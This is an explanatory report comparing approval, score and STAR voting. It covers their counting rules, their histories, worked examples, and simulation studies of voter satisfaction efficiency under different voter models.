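# Approval, score and STAR voting compared: voter satisfaction, strategic voting and clone candidates

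## How approval, score and STAR voting choose a winner

Approval, score and STAR voting are methods for electing one person from several candidates. In all three, voters judge each candidate separately, so supporting one doesn't reduce the support they can give another. This isn't true of plurality voting, in which each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, or of most ranked ballots, on which voters put the candidates in order and only one can come first.

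Reformers turned to such ballots because plurality voting can split a majority's votes among similar candidates. In 1970 the conservative James Buckley won a United States Senate seat in New York with 39 percent of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, shared the other 61 percent. In *Approval Voting* (1978), Brams and Fishburn judged that a majority almost surely preferred either of them to Buckley, but a Goodell supporter could not also vote for Ottinger.

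### The ballots and the counts

Under approval voting, each voter can mark any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most marks wins. With three candidates, a voter can fill in the ballot in eight ways. Marking everyone has the same effect as marking no one, so the voter has seven choices that differ in effect, compared with four under plurality (a vote for one of the three candidates, or an abstention).

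In score voting, also known as range voting, each voter gives every candidate a number instead of a mark, and the highest total wins. This report uses whole numbers from 0 to 5. In a short reference entry titled *Range voting*, the mathematician Warren D. Smith, the method's best-known advocate, describes ballots running from 0 to 9 and from 0 to 99. He compares average scores instead of totals, which can change the result only if voters may leave a candidate unscored. The endpoints of the scale don't affect who wins, because stretching or shifting every score in the same way does the same to every total. The number of steps between them does matter, since it limits how finely a voter can separate the candidates.

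STAR stands for Score Then Automatic Runoff. Its voters fill in the same 0-to-5 ballot, with the numbers presented as stars. The official rules, in STAR Voting Action's *STAR Voting Technical Specifications* (2024), set out two rounds of counting:

1. In the scoring round, officials add up each candidate's stars. The two candidates with the highest totals become the finalists.
2. In the automatic runoff, officials return to the same ballots and count each one as a single vote for whichever finalist it scores higher. The finalist with more votes wins.

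A ballot that scores both finalists equally counts as "no preference" and is left out of the runoff percentages. Any other ballot counts as one full vote for the finalist it scores higher, whether the scores are 5 and 4 or 5 and 0. If two candidates tie for a place in the runoff, the place goes to the one whom more voters scored higher. A tie in the runoff itself goes to the finalist with more stars.

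Approval voting is score voting on a two-point scale. Smith (2000) describes this geometrically in *Range voting*. With three candidates, every score ballot is a point in a cube with one axis per candidate, and the approval ballots are the cube's corners. *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (Hillinger, 2005) groups both methods under the name utilitarian voting, which covers any rule that lets voters give any candidate any score on the scale and elects the candidate with the highest total.

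STAR adds one pairwise comparison to score voting. It takes the two candidates with the highest total scores and elects the pairwise winner, the one whom more voters prefer. STAR and score voting therefore elect different people only when the candidate with the second-highest total is the pairwise winner.

On a two-point ballot, the automatic runoff can never change the result. A voter who marks both finalists, or neither, adds the same amount to each total, so the gap between the totals equals the number of voters who marked only the leader minus the number who marked only the runner-up. That is also the runoff margin. The runoff can change a result only if some voters use scores between the lowest and the highest.

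### Where the methods came from

Several people arrived at approval voting independently. Guy Ottewell described it in a 1968 essay, which was published in 1977 and is now part of Universal Workshop's pamphlet *Approval Voting*. Robert Weber recalls in *Approval Voting* (1995) that he proposed it as a graduate student at Cornell, prompted by the 1970 Senate race and by an Ithaca mayoral election a year later, which the winner took with 29.1 percent. The political scientist Steven Brams came to it in 1976 through "negative voting", in which a voter may vote either for or against one candidate. With three candidates the two methods are equivalent, since a vote against one has the same effect as approving the other two. Brams's 1978 article with the mathematician Peter Fishburn became the founding analysis. Their later history, *Going from Theory to Practice* (2003), credits Weber with the name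 and traces the practice to thirteenth-century Venice and to papal elections.

Advocates of score voting also claim Venice as a precedent, arguing that its electors used a three-point scale. Their history, *Who invented score voting?*, credits Smith with the first simulation study to include the method, in 1999–2000. In 2005 Smith and Jan Kok founded RangeVoting.org to campaign for score voting.

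STAR dates from 2014. According to the Equal Vote Coalition's *Origin Story*, the idea came out of a conference at the University of Oregon, where supporters of rated and ranked ballots each dismissed the other's proposals as unworkable. The new method kept the scores and added a count of preferences. Its ballot originally ran from 0 to 9, and in 2017 the coalition shortened the scale to 0–5 and adopted the present name.

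Smith (2018), in *STAR voting*, names Rob Richie, Clay Shentrup and Mark Frohnmayer as the inventors. Under score voting, a candidate can lose even when 51 percent of voters give that candidate their sole top score. Smith says, based on what Frohnmayer told him at the time, that the runoff was meant to answer people who objected to this. Smith admits to a bias against STAR. On the other side is Sara Wolk, who directs the Equal Vote Coalition and is the lead author of the main academic paper presenting the method. *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (2023) describes the method's aim as fixing the limitations of score voting and other leading proposals.

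### One election, counted three ways

Suppose 100 voters choose among A, B and C. Of these, 55 like B best, find A fairly good and want to avoid C, so they score B 5, A 3 and C 0. The other 45 score A 5, B 3 and C 0.

| Candidate | Score from 55 voters | Score from 45 voters | Score total | Runoff votes | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 390 | 45 | 100 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 410 | 55 | 100 |
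| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Score voting elects B, who receives 55 × 5 + 45 × 3 = 410 points against A's 55 × 3 + 45 × 5 = 390. Under STAR, A and B become the finalists and B wins the runoff by 55 to 45.

The approval column is based on the assumption that each voter approves every candidate they score above their own average. That average is (5 + 3 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 2.7, so all 100 voters approve both A and B, and the two tie. The score ballots record that 55 voters prefer B to A. Those voters could express that preference on an approval ballot only by approving B and not A, which would leave no distinction between A and C.

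### From feelings to ballots

In voting theory, a voter's utility for a candidate is a number for how satisfied the voter would be if that candidate won. Utilities have no natural upper limit. Smith points out that if ballots accepted any number, a single dishonest voter could decide the election by claiming an enormous utility for one candidate. Ballots therefore have a fixed minimum and maximum, and voters must fit their utilities into that range.

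The usual way to do this in models is normalising. The voter gives the favourite the maximum and the least liked candidate 0, and places everyone else in proportion:

score = 5 × (utility − lowest utility) ÷ (highest utility − lowest utility), rounded to a whole number.

A voter with utilities of 80 for B, 68 for A and 55 for C gives A a score of 5 × 13 ÷ 25 = 2.6, which rounds to 3. A voter with utilities of 100, 60 and 0 also gives A a 3. Both cast the ballot B5 A3 C0, although the result matters four times as much to the second voter, whose utilities span 100 points rather than 25. Normalising keeps the proportions within each voter's preferences but discards differences in strength between voters.

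A sincere ballot depends only on the voter's own feelings about the candidates. For score voting and STAR, Wolk and colleagues and most other modellers treat a ballot of normalised scores as sincere. The definition is less settled for approval voting, because the voter has to turn a range of feelings into a yes or a no for each candidate.

Weber derives the above-average rule by considering a voter who knows nothing about how others will vote. An extra approval matters only if it decides a near-tie between the approved candidate and a rival, in which case the voter gains the candidate's utility minus the rival's. If every near-tie is equally likely, the voter should add up these differences over all the rivals and approve the candidate when the sum is positive, which happens exactly when the candidate's utility is above average. For the 55 voters in the example, approving A gains 3 points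 against C and loses 2 against B, a sum of +1, so they approve A.

Brams and Fishburn use "sincere" more loosely, for any ballot that doesn't approve a candidate while leaving out one the voter prefers. A B supporter can then sincerely approve B alone or both B and A. In the example, if everyone approves only a favourite, B wins by 55 to 45. If only the 45 A supporters also approve B, B wins by 100 to 45. If only the 55 B supporters also approve A, A wins by 100 to 55. In their simulations, Wolk and colleagues set the cutoff for sincere approval 40 percent of the way from a voter's average utility for the candidates to the utility of the favourite. If the scores in the example are utilities, the cutoff is 3.6, so every voter approves one candidate and B wins. How well approval voting appears to serve sincere voters therefore depends partly on where the modeller sets the cutoff.

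A strategic ballot also takes account of who is likely to win. If polls show C far behind, the 55 B supporters have little reason to protect themselves against C, and approving A mostly helps their favourite's only serious rival, so they do better to approve B alone. This ballot doesn't misstate their preferences, and it would pass Brams and Fishburn's test of sincerity. A ballot is strategic because of the information the voter uses, whether or not it misreports an order of preference.

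### The highest total and the majority's choice

In the A–B–C example, B has both the highest total and majority support against each rival, but these can belong to different candidates. Smith's critique of STAR includes a case with three candidates, here called X, Y and Z. Of 100 voters, 51 score X 5, Z 4 and Y 0, while 49 score Y 5, Z 4 and X 0. Smith presents these as exaggerated ballots, but they could equally reflect voters' real feelings. Score voting elects Z, with 400 points to X's 255 and Y's 245. Approval voting with the above-average rule also elects Z, with all 100 approvals. Under STAR, the finalists are Z and X, and X wins the runoff by 51 to 49.

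Choosing X over Z raises satisfaction by one point for each of 51 voters and lowers it by four points for each of the other 49. A pairwise count reflects only the direction of each preference, so the 51 small gains outweigh the 49 large losses. A sum of scores also reflects the size of each preference. The two methods disagree only because of this difference, and they can disagree whenever the smaller group cares more than the larger one.

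Smith calls the outcome with the highest summed utility "best for society", and simulation studies base their measure, voter satisfaction efficiency, on the same idea. Weber defends this standard by arguing that voters who do not yet know whether they will be in a mildly satisfied majority or a strongly opposed minority would want a method that elects the candidate with the highest average utility. But Weber also notes that in a single election between two candidates, even voters with a slight preference have every reason to use their full voting weight, so the majority's candidate wins under any method.

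The rival standard goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that the winner should be the candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others. Some elections have no such candidate, now called the Condorcet winner. If one voter ranks three candidates in the order abc, another bca and a third cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

STAR comes closer than score voting to meeting Condorcet's standard, but it compares only one pair of candidates head to head. In another of Smith's examples, with 43 voters, the score totals for P, Q and R are 95, 90 and 85 respectively. P beats Q in the runoff by 25 to 18. R is the Condorcet winner, and would have beaten P by 24 to 19 and Q by 25 to 18, but misses the runoff by finishing third on score. Approval voting does worse by this standard. Under the above-average rule, every voter in the example approves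 only a favourite, and Q wins with 18 approvals despite losing to both rivals head to head.

Score voting can also fall short of its ideal of electing the candidate with the highest total utility, because it adds up normalised scores, not utilities. Suppose that the 55 B supporters in the first example have the mild utilities given earlier (80 for B, 68 for A, 55 for C) and that the 45 A supporters have strong ones (100 for A, 60 for B, 0 for C). The ballots are the same as before, so B still wins by 410 to 390, but total utility is 8,240 under A and 7,100 under B.

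Normalised scores also depend on who else is running. If Y withdrew from the X–Y–Z race and the voters normalised their scores again, 51 of them would score X 5 and Z 0, and the other 49 would do the reverse. X would then win by 255 to 245, although Z won while Y was in the race. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised this objection to adding up normalised utilities, in a passage that Hillinger quotes. Hillinger replies that voters can score each candidate against a fixed scale of their own, in which case a withdrawal changes no one's score. But a voter who does this may leave the top or bottom of the scale unused, and then has less influence on the totals than one who normalises.

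## What voter satisfaction efficiency measures

A single election can show that two methods can elect different winners, but comparing how well they perform requires an average over many elections, including those in which both elect the same person. Real elections can't provide that average because ballots don't reveal voters' utilities, so researchers simulate elections. A computer generates an electorate and its utilities, fills in the ballots, counts them under each method and records how satisfied the voters are with each winner. Voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) summarizes thousands of these results as one percentage per method.

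### The formula

VSE places a voting method between two benchmarks. One is voters' average satisfaction if the candidate with the highest total utility always won. The other is their average satisfaction if a randomly chosen candidate won, which equals the average utility of all the candidates.

VSE = (satisfaction with the method's winner − satisfaction with a random winner) ÷ (satisfaction with the best winner − satisfaction with a random winner)

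Suppose utilities run from 0 to 5 and that, over many simulated elections, the best candidate averages 4.1, a random candidate 3.0 and the method's winner 3.9. The method gains 0.9 over a random candidate, out of a possible 1.1, so its VSE is 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 82 percent. A method that always elected the best candidate would have a VSE of 100 percent, and one that did worse on average than picking a winner at random would have a negative VSE.

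VSE can also be calculated from Bayesian regret, the average satisfaction lost by not electing the best candidate. Here the method's regret is 4.1 − 3.9 = 0.2, and a random winner's is 4.1 − 3.0 = 1.1. VSE is 1 minus the ratio of the method's regret to the random winner's, which is again 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 82 percent.

Smith's *Bayesian Regret for Dummies* (2006) describes the calculation as a repeated simulation. Each run creates a new electorate and gives every voter a utility for every candidate. The voters fill in their ballots, with or without simulated polls to guide them, and the simulation finds the winner. It then subtracts the voters' total utility for the winner from the highest total for any candidate. Smith averaged these differences over a million or more runs for each figure in the tables.

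Shentrup gives two reasons for rescaling raw regret in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*. Lower numbers are better, which confuses newcomers, and the units are arbitrary. Smith's figures for sincere plurality voting illustrate the second problem. Plurality's regret falls from 0.486 when utilities are random to 0.379 when they depend on two political issues, but a random winner's regret falls proportionally more, from 1.502 to 1.005. Plurality's score on the rescaled measure therefore drops from 67.6 to 62.3 percent, even though its raw regret improves.

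### From "effectiveness" to VSE

The formula appears in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (Weber, 1978), which combines three papers from the previous year and calls the measure "effectiveness". endolith's online transcription, *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*, gives the main passages. Weber used a "random society", in which each voter's utility for each candidate is a random number between 0 and 1, and calculated the limit that effectiveness approaches as the number of voters grows.

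Weber found that with only two candidates, every method amounts to a majority vote, and its effectiveness is √(2/3), or 81.65 percent, even when everyone votes honestly. It falls short of 100 percent because a vote records which candidate someone prefers but not by how much. On average, a voter's two utilities differ by 1/3, while the root-mean-square difference is √(1/6), or about 0.41. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8165, which is the correlation between a voter's choice and the difference between their utilities for the two candidates.

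Bordley (1983), in *A Pragmatic Method for Evaluating Election Schemes through Simulation*, moved the comparison to computer simulation, testing six election systems. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, introduced the term "social-utility efficiency" and added voters whose preferences depend on their political positions. Merrill separately reported Condorcet efficiency, which is how often a method elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

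Smith credits the idea of regret to Bordley and, through Bordley, to a 1955 work by the economist John Harsanyi. The simulations Smith published in 2000 were much larger, covering 30 systems in 144 scenarios, and they included strategic voters and voters who misjudge the candidates. Smith also suspected a bug in Merrill's program, because it gave every method 100 percent in two-candidate elections.

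The more likely explanation is that the definitions differ. Merrill normalised each voter's utilities before looking for the best candidate. With two candidates, normalising gives every voter a 1 and a 0, so the candidate with more votes always has the higher total. Weber and Smith left the utilities as they were, so a strongly opposed minority could outweigh a lukewarm majority.

Jameson Quinn, a co-author of the main academic paper on STAR, used the term voter satisfaction efficiency for simulations he published in 2017. The open-source library *Election Simulator 3000*, last updated in October 2026, treats this term and Merrill's as synonyms. It also reproduces Weber's calculations by brute force, giving 75.10 percent for plurality with three candidates, compared with Weber's exact figure of 75.00.

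### What 82 percent does not mean

A VSE of 82 percent means that a method's winners provide 82 percent of the available satisfaction, not that the method elects the candidate with the highest total utility in 82 percent of elections. Researchers use both measures, as Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) note in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*.

A method's VSE can differ widely from how often it elects the best candidate. Suppose four candidates have average utilities of 4.1, 4.0, 2.0 and 1.9, so that a random winner gives 3.0 on average. A method that always elects the second candidate never elects the best one, yet its VSE is 1.0 ÷ 1.1, or 91 percent. A method that elects the first candidate nine times out of ten and the last one the tenth time averages 3.88, for a VSE of 80 percent. The second method scores lower because electing the last candidate loses 2.2 points of utility,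 22 times the 0.1 lost by electing the second.

VSE also gives more weight to elections in which more is at stake, because it averages satisfaction across elections before dividing. Suppose that in one election the best candidate would give voters an average satisfaction of 4.0 and a random one 3.0, and the method elects the best. In another, the best would give 3.1 and a random one 3.0, and the method elects someone who gives 2.9. Scored separately, the two elections get +100 percent and −100 percent, which average to zero. VSE divides the average gain over a random candidate, 0.45, by the largest possible average gain, 0.55, to get 82 percent. The result is high because the mistake in the second election lowered satisfaction by only 0.2.

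In practice the two measures are often close. In Weber's random society with two candidates and many voters, the better candidate wins about 80.4 percent of the time, and effectiveness is 81.65 percent. Green-Armytage and colleagues calculated both measures for their 54 voting rules, found little difference and published only the share of elections won by the best candidate. Their percentages are therefore not VSE figures.

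Readers cannot safely compare VSE figures from different simulations. Weber's effectiveness for plurality, for example, falls from 81.65 percent with two candidates to 75 percent with three and 49.79 percent with ten. A difference of a few points between two methods is informative only if both were tested on the same electorates.

### Three ways to generate voters

The source of the utilities matters at least as much. Researchers have mostly used three kinds of voter model.

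In **impartial culture**, Weber's random society, the modeller draws every utility independently, so a voter's opinion of one candidate is unrelated to their opinion of any other candidate or to other voters' opinions. This makes the mathematics tractable and leaves the modeller almost nothing to adjust.

Impartial culture also makes candidates differ in quality only by chance, and in a large electorate these differences nearly average out. By Weber's formula, with 10,000 voters the better of two candidates has an expected average utility of about 0.5016, while a typical candidate has 0.5. VSE rescales that gap of 0.0016 to a range from 0 to 100 percent. Green-Armytage and colleagues object that in such a model all candidates in a large plurality election would receive almost equal shares of the vote, which plainly does not happen in real elections. Impartial culture also produces too many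 Condorcet cycles, circular majorities that leave an election without a Condorcet winner.

When majorities are this thin, voters' rankings are a relatively weak guide to which candidate has the higher total utility, so ballots that record strength of preference have an unusually large advantage. Green-Armytage and colleagues found that the Condorcet winner was less likely to have the highest utility under impartial culture than in their spatial and survey-based elections.

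**Spatial models** represent voters and candidates as points in a space whose dimensions are political issues. The closer a candidate is to a voter, the higher the voter's utility for that candidate. As in real politics, a voter who likes one candidate will therefore usually like others nearby.

In the usual version, the points follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Suppose voters are spread around 0 on a single left–right line with a standard deviation of 1, and two candidates stand at −0.2 and 0.5. The roughly 56 percent of voters to the left of the midpoint, 0.15, prefer the first candidate. Because of the symmetry, the candidate nearest the centre beats every rival in this way, so there are essentially no cycles, and that candidate also has the highest average utility. The majority standard and the satisfaction standard therefore nearly always pick the same person, which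 helps any method that relies on pairwise comparisons.

Smith's 2000 simulations used a variant in which each voter and candidate has a stance between −1 and 1 on each issue, and a voter's utility from a candidate is the sum of the products of their stances, plus a random amount. Before the random amount is added, voters prefer a more extreme candidate on their own side to one who matches them exactly. For example, a voter at (0.5, 0.5) gets 0.5 from a candidate with identical views and 1.0 from a candidate at (1, 1). If voters' stances are spread evenly around zero, centrist candidates have no advantage and every candidate's average utility is about the same, so the candidates are nearly tied, as in impartial culture.

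**Clustered models** give up the symmetry. Wolk and colleagues build theirs in three steps:

1. They divide importance among issues by letting the first issue take a random share, the next a random share of what remains, and so on until very little is left.
2. They sort the issues into groups, called "views".
3. Within each view, they sort the voters into clusters, each with its own typical position and spread.

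Each new voter either joins an existing cluster, with a probability that rises with the cluster's size, or starts a new one. At the paper's default setting, 101 voters form about five clusters per view on average. The clustering starts afresh in each view, so two voters can agree on one group of issues and disagree on another. Uneven clusters can also produce cycles.

Wolk and colleagues write that the model can reproduce real election scenarios, including cycles, as precisely as desired. The weakness of this flexibility is that the modeller decides how often difficult cases occur. They argue that the model is realistic because it avoids the excess of cycles in one older model and the shortage in the other. To test whether their choices mattered, they reran the simulations with impartial culture, with two- and three-dimensional spatial models, and with 3, 9 and 12 candidates instead of 6,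 and they report broadly similar results. They also say that Quinn's early work on the models came before serious campaigning for STAR, and that Quinn had hoped to find support for a different family of methods, which includes Majority Judgment.

Survey data provide a check on the random models. Green-Armytage and colleagues used the ratings that Germans gave politicians in 610 Politbarometer surveys between 1977 and 2008. They treated every set of three politicians as a race, which produced 126,637 elections, and built another 847 from American survey data. The ratings come from real people, but they are answers on a bounded scale, so they lose some of the information about strength of feeling that the random models include in full.

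The ranking of voting methods can depend on the choice of model. In announcing two later proofs, Smith reported that score voting is optimal for sincere voters in one model, while Condorcet methods are asymptotically optimal, and better than score voting, in another. Smith warned that these results were sensitive to the exact definition of the model. The evidence for a method is therefore stronger if it does well under all three kinds of voter model than if it comes first under only one.

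### Can one person's satisfaction be added to another's?

Adding utilities treats a point of satisfaction for one voter as equal to a point for another. Economists have long disputed whether this comparison is meaningful, and the answer can completely change a result.

In the earlier A–B–C example with mild B supporters and strong A supporters, total utility is 8,240 under A, 7,100 under B and 3,025 under C, for an average of about 6,122. Electing B therefore gives an efficiency of (7,100 − 6,122) ÷ (8,240 − 6,122), or 46 percent. If the modeller first normalises each voter's utilities, as Merrill did, B has the highest total and electing B gives an efficiency of 100 percent.

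Green-Armytage and colleagues reply that researchers don't need to know any real voter's utility to evaluate a voting rule, because a rule that tends to maximise total utility in simulated elections should also tend to do so in real ones. This deals with the difficulty of measuring utility but leaves open what the common unit means, since simulated voters share one only because the modeller gave it to them.

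Weber's third paper offers a better answer. It follows a single voter through many random elections and compares the utility that voter can expect from the elected candidate, from a random one and from the best one. Every term in the formula belongs to the same person, so it doesn't compare utilities between people. Weber shows that this is equivalent to adding up everyone's utilities when all voters draw theirs from the same distribution, as they do in a random society. In models where some groups care more than others, the single voter would have to weigh the chance of being in one group against the chance of being in another, which again requires comparing utilities between people.

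VSE also doesn't depend on how satisfaction is spread among voters. An outcome that gives every voter a satisfaction of 3 counts the same as one that gives half of them 5 and the other half 1. Someone who mainly wants elections to avoid leaving many people miserable would need a different measure.

### Majority and median standards

Shentrup illustrates how VSE can conflict with majority rule using three brothers who must share one piece of fruit. Their utilities are 7, 9 and 11 for an orange, 8, 10 and 0 for a banana, and 2, 3 and 4 for an apple. Two of the three prefer the banana to the orange, but the banana's average utility of 6 equals the average of all three options, so choosing it gives a VSE of zero. Shentrup once firmly believed that the banana should win, but later decided that a small loss for two boys mattered less than a large one for the third.

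Another advocate's post, Technically Exists' *Why I like STAR voting*, tells a similar story about a vegetarian sharing a pizza and reports surveys in which most people side with the vegetarian. It concedes that people may judge politics differently from pizza, but argues that a political setting introduces its own bias because people have learned to equate democracy with majority rule.

The conflict affects STAR. In the X–Y–Z race, STAR elects X over the compromise candidate Z. If the scores are the voters' utilities, X's total is 255, Z's is 400 and the average of all three is 300. Electing X gives an efficiency of (255 − 300) ÷ (400 − 300), or −45 percent, worse than picking a winner at random. A committed majoritarian would see this as a fault in the measure.

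X is also the best candidate by a median standard, which picks the candidate with the highest middle rating. The median ratings are 5 for X, 4 for Z and 0 for Y. Majority Judgment elects winners this way. A single voter with an enormous utility can't move a median far, so the standard depends less on exact comparisons between people. But it ignores how badly the losing side fares. If the 49 voters who give X a 0 disliked X ten times as much, the median would not change.

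How often the standards conflict depends on how strength of feeling is distributed among voters. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) makes this point for a choice between two policies. The vote shows what share of people prefer each policy, but not whether the majority's choice has the higher total utility. The majority's choice was not the best candidate about 10 percent of the time in Smith's two-candidate simulations and nearly 20 percent of the time in Weber's random society.

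### Candidates and campaigns

The simulations behind VSE usually assume a fixed set of candidates, although a voting method can influence who stands and what they promise. Dellis and Oak (2013) begin with an example in which letting voters cast more votes than plurality allows appears to produce more centrist policy, and so higher total satisfaction. They point out that the example assumes a fixed set of candidates, then examine what happens without that assumption. Merrill's spatial simulations suggested that under plurality and two runoff systems, candidates who want to win would not all converge on the median voter. Ignoring how each method affects candidates' positions may therefore hide real differences between methods.

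Holding the candidates fixed ensures that any difference in VSE comes from the ballots and the way each method counts them. But it leaves out slower effects. Green-Armytage and colleagues give the example of voters who habitually abandon third parties. In any one election this may raise or lower total satisfaction, but over time it protects the two established parties from competition and weakens their incentive to perform well.

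Technically Exists suggests treating a simulated result as an upper bound on real performance, because real-life complications are unlikely to combine in a method's favour. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it may not always hold. Wolk and colleagues found that voters who considered the polls raised VSE under every method that gave them a reason to consider them. In those cases, a simulation with only sincere voters would understate how well the method works.

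## Satisfaction when voters are sincere

If voters could write their true utilities on a ballot, adding them up would elect the best candidate every time, and VSE would be 100 percent. None of the three methods allows this. Sincere voters stretch their utilities to fit the scale, which hides how strongly they feel compared with other people, and then round to whole numbers. Approval voting allows only a yes or a no for each candidate. STAR uses the scores to choose two finalists, but its runoff counts only which finalist each voter scored higher.

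### What each step costs

We can calculate each loss in Weber's random society, where utilities are independent and random. With a large electorate, the VSE of any method that adds up ballots equals the correlation, across voters, between the gap separating two candidates on a voter's ballot and the gap between the voter's utilities for them.

Normalising weakens this link, because voters with very different stakes can cast identical ballots. Suppose voters could give fractional scores, so that normalising were the only loss. VSE would then be the average spread between a voter's favourite and least liked candidate, divided by the root-mean-square spread. With three candidates this is 0.5 ÷ 0.548, or 91.3 percent. For n candidates the formula is

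VSE = √( (n − 1)(n + 2) ÷ (n(n + 1)) ).

With five candidates it gives 96.6 percent, close to the 96.7 percent that Shentrup reports for score voting from four million runs of Smith's simulator with five candidates, 20 sincere voters and random utilities.

Rounding lowers VSE far less. With three candidates, the 0-to-5 scale lowers it from 91.3 to 91.1 percent, and a 0-to-2 scale to 90.2. These results fit the early simulations that Wolk and colleagues cite for choosing STAR's scale, in which six levels clearly beat coarser ballots and further levels brought diminishing returns.

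On an approval ballot, the result depends on where voters draw the line. Take three candidates and place the middle one between 0 (as bad as the least liked) and 1 (as good as the favourite). If voters approve the middle candidate whenever that position is above some cutoff c, then

VSE = 0.75 + c(1 − c) ÷ 2.

Approving every above-average candidate puts c at 0.5, the best possible value, and gives voter satisfaction of 87.5 percent. Wolk and colleagues use a stricter cutoff, 40 percent of the way from the average to the favourite, which puts c at 0.75 and gives 84.4 percent. If all voters approve only their favourite, c is 1 and approval voting becomes plurality, which gives 75 percent.

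Voters also gain by deciding how many candidates to approve. When every voter must approve exactly half of six candidates, *Election Simulator 3000* gives a VSE of 81.2 percent. When each voter instead approves the candidates they rate above their own average, VSE is about 86.7 percent.

The same approach works for STAR, but the calculation is longer because the runoff combines score totals with a pairwise count. The table gives the results for three candidates and a large electorate.

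| Ballot and count | VSE in the random society |
|---|---|
| Score, fractional scores | 91.3% |
| Score, 0–5 | 91.1% |
| Score, 0–2 | 90.2% |
| Approval, above-average cutoff | 87.5% |
| STAR, 0–5 | 85.4% |
| Approval, 40 percent cutoff | 84.4% |
| Approval, favourite only (plurality) | 75.0% |

The runoff lowers satisfaction by nearly six points here because of the voter model. In the random society, the spread of a voter's utilities is unrelated to where the middle candidate falls within it, so one point of score represents the same amount of utility, on average, on every ballot. The candidate with the highest total is therefore the best available guess at the best candidate, and electing someone else in the runoff lowers satisfaction on average.

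A coarse scale reduces this effect. With fractional scores, STAR's VSE would be 83.7 percent, lower than on the 0-to-5 ballot. Rounding leads some voters who only slightly prefer one candidate to another to score them equally. If those two are the finalists, these ballots don't affect the runoff, and voters with stronger preferences decide it.

Early critics of STAR expected the opposite. In the online discussion that Shentrup (2014) opened with *Instant Score-off*, Toby Pereira replied that a 0-to-5 range would be "awful" because it would keep people out of the second round. In this model, keeping those people out improves the result when voters are sincere.

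### A runoff that hurts and a runoff that helps

Smith gives an example with 29 voters in which the clear leader on total score loses the runoff. Nine voters score A 5, B 1 and C 0. Twelve score B 5, C 1 and A 0. Eight score C 5, A 1 and B 0. The totals are 69 for B, 53 for A and 52 for C, so A and B advance to the runoff, which A wins by 17 to 12.

The eight C supporters decide the outcome, although they rate A only one point above B. If the scores are the voters' utilities, the three candidates' totals average 58, and electing A gives an efficiency of (53 − 58) ÷ (69 − 58), or −45 percent. Score voting elects B and has an efficiency of 100 percent.

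The runoff can also repair damage that normalising has done. Suppose 100 voters choose among D, E and F, with these utilities and, in brackets, the scores that normalising produces:

| Candidate | 55 voters | 45 voters | Total utility | Score total | Runoff votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 (5) | 40 (0) | 7,300 | 275 | 55 |
| E | 80 (4) | 60 (5) | 7,100 | 445 | 45 |
| F | 0 (0) | 48 (2) | 2,160 | 90 | – |

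Every voter sees the same 20-point difference between D and E, so D, the larger group's choice, is the best candidate. The 55 voters who prefer D loathe F, so normalising shrinks their 20-point difference to one point of score. The other 45 have no strong feelings about any candidate, so normalising stretches their difference to five points. Score voting therefore elects E by a wide margin, for an efficiency of 89 percent. STAR sends D and E to the runoff and elects D, for 100 percent.

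STAR's runoff helps when the majority's choice between the finalists also has the higher total utility. In a spatial model with a symmetric bell curve of voters and equally important issues, this always holds in a large electorate, because the finalist nearer the centre has both the majority and the higher total utility. Apart from rare effects of rounding, whenever the runoff reverses the score result in such a model, the outcome improves, so STAR does at least as well as score voting. In the random society, reversals do harm on average. Which method does better with sincere voters therefore depends largely on the voter model.

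### Smith's simulations: score ahead

The simulations Smith published in 2000 predate STAR, but they include score voting followed by a separate runoff between the top two candidates. Smith points out that this gives the same result as STAR when everyone is honest, because voters repeat their first-round preferences in the runoff. The match isn't exact on a 0-to-5 ballot, since a voter who scored both finalists equally could still choose between them in a separate runoff. Smith found that with only honest voters, score voting with a runoff does "a lot worse" than plain score voting.

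Shentrup's table of results from the same simulator shows how far sincere approval voting trailed score voting. It covers five candidates under two voter models:

| Method, honest voters | Random utilities, 20 voters | Two political issues, 50 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Approval | 86.3% | 83.5% |

Approval's 86.3 percent is close to the figure expected in a random society where voters approve every candidate they rate above average. Centrist candidates have little advantage in either of Smith's models, so majority support is a weak guide to total utility. Under these conditions, a runoff should lower voter satisfaction.

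Smith and Shentrup both campaign for score voting, though Shentrup also helped to invent STAR and is less critical of it. In the 2014 discussion, Smith argued that STAR's runoff replaces the right winner with the wrong one, and that score voting is almost the only method that lets a strongly affected minority prevail over a mildly interested majority. Shentrup called STAR a possible "pragmatic compromise" between those who want to maximise satisfaction and those who want majority rule.

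### Quinn's 2017 simulations: STAR ahead

Jameson Quinn's simulations tested the same methods on a different electorate. The Center for Election Science, which backs approval voting and where Quinn was then vice chair, published the documentation. Quinn's main voter model is an early version of the clustered one that Wolk and colleagues later used. In it, each cluster also has its own level of concern about its issues, so some voters have much more at stake than others, and normalising discards that information.

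Each simulated election had six candidates. Quinn tested score voting on three scales (0–2, 0–10 and 0–1000) and approval voting with two models of honest voters. In IdealApproval, everyone approves all candidates with above-average utility. In BulletyApproval60, 60 percent of voters approve only their favourite and the rest follow the above-average rule. In the random society with three candidates, this mixture would have a VSE of 80 percent, compared with 87.5 percent for the above-average rule alone and 75 percent for plurality.

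Quinn also sorted the elections by difficulty. In almost half, the Condorcet winner also had the most first choices, so any reasonable method should easily elect that candidate. Only about 2 percent had a Condorcet cycle. Most of the difference between methods therefore comes from the other half, such as the 9 percent or so in which the Condorcet winner would finish last in a plurality race among the three strongest candidates.

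Equal Vote, the main group campaigning for STAR, reports on its page *Election Accuracy* that STAR's VSE with honest voters was over 98 percent. It also reports that STAR beat every other method with a serious campaign behind it, many by large margins, and that only Ranked Pairs, a Condorcet method, came close.

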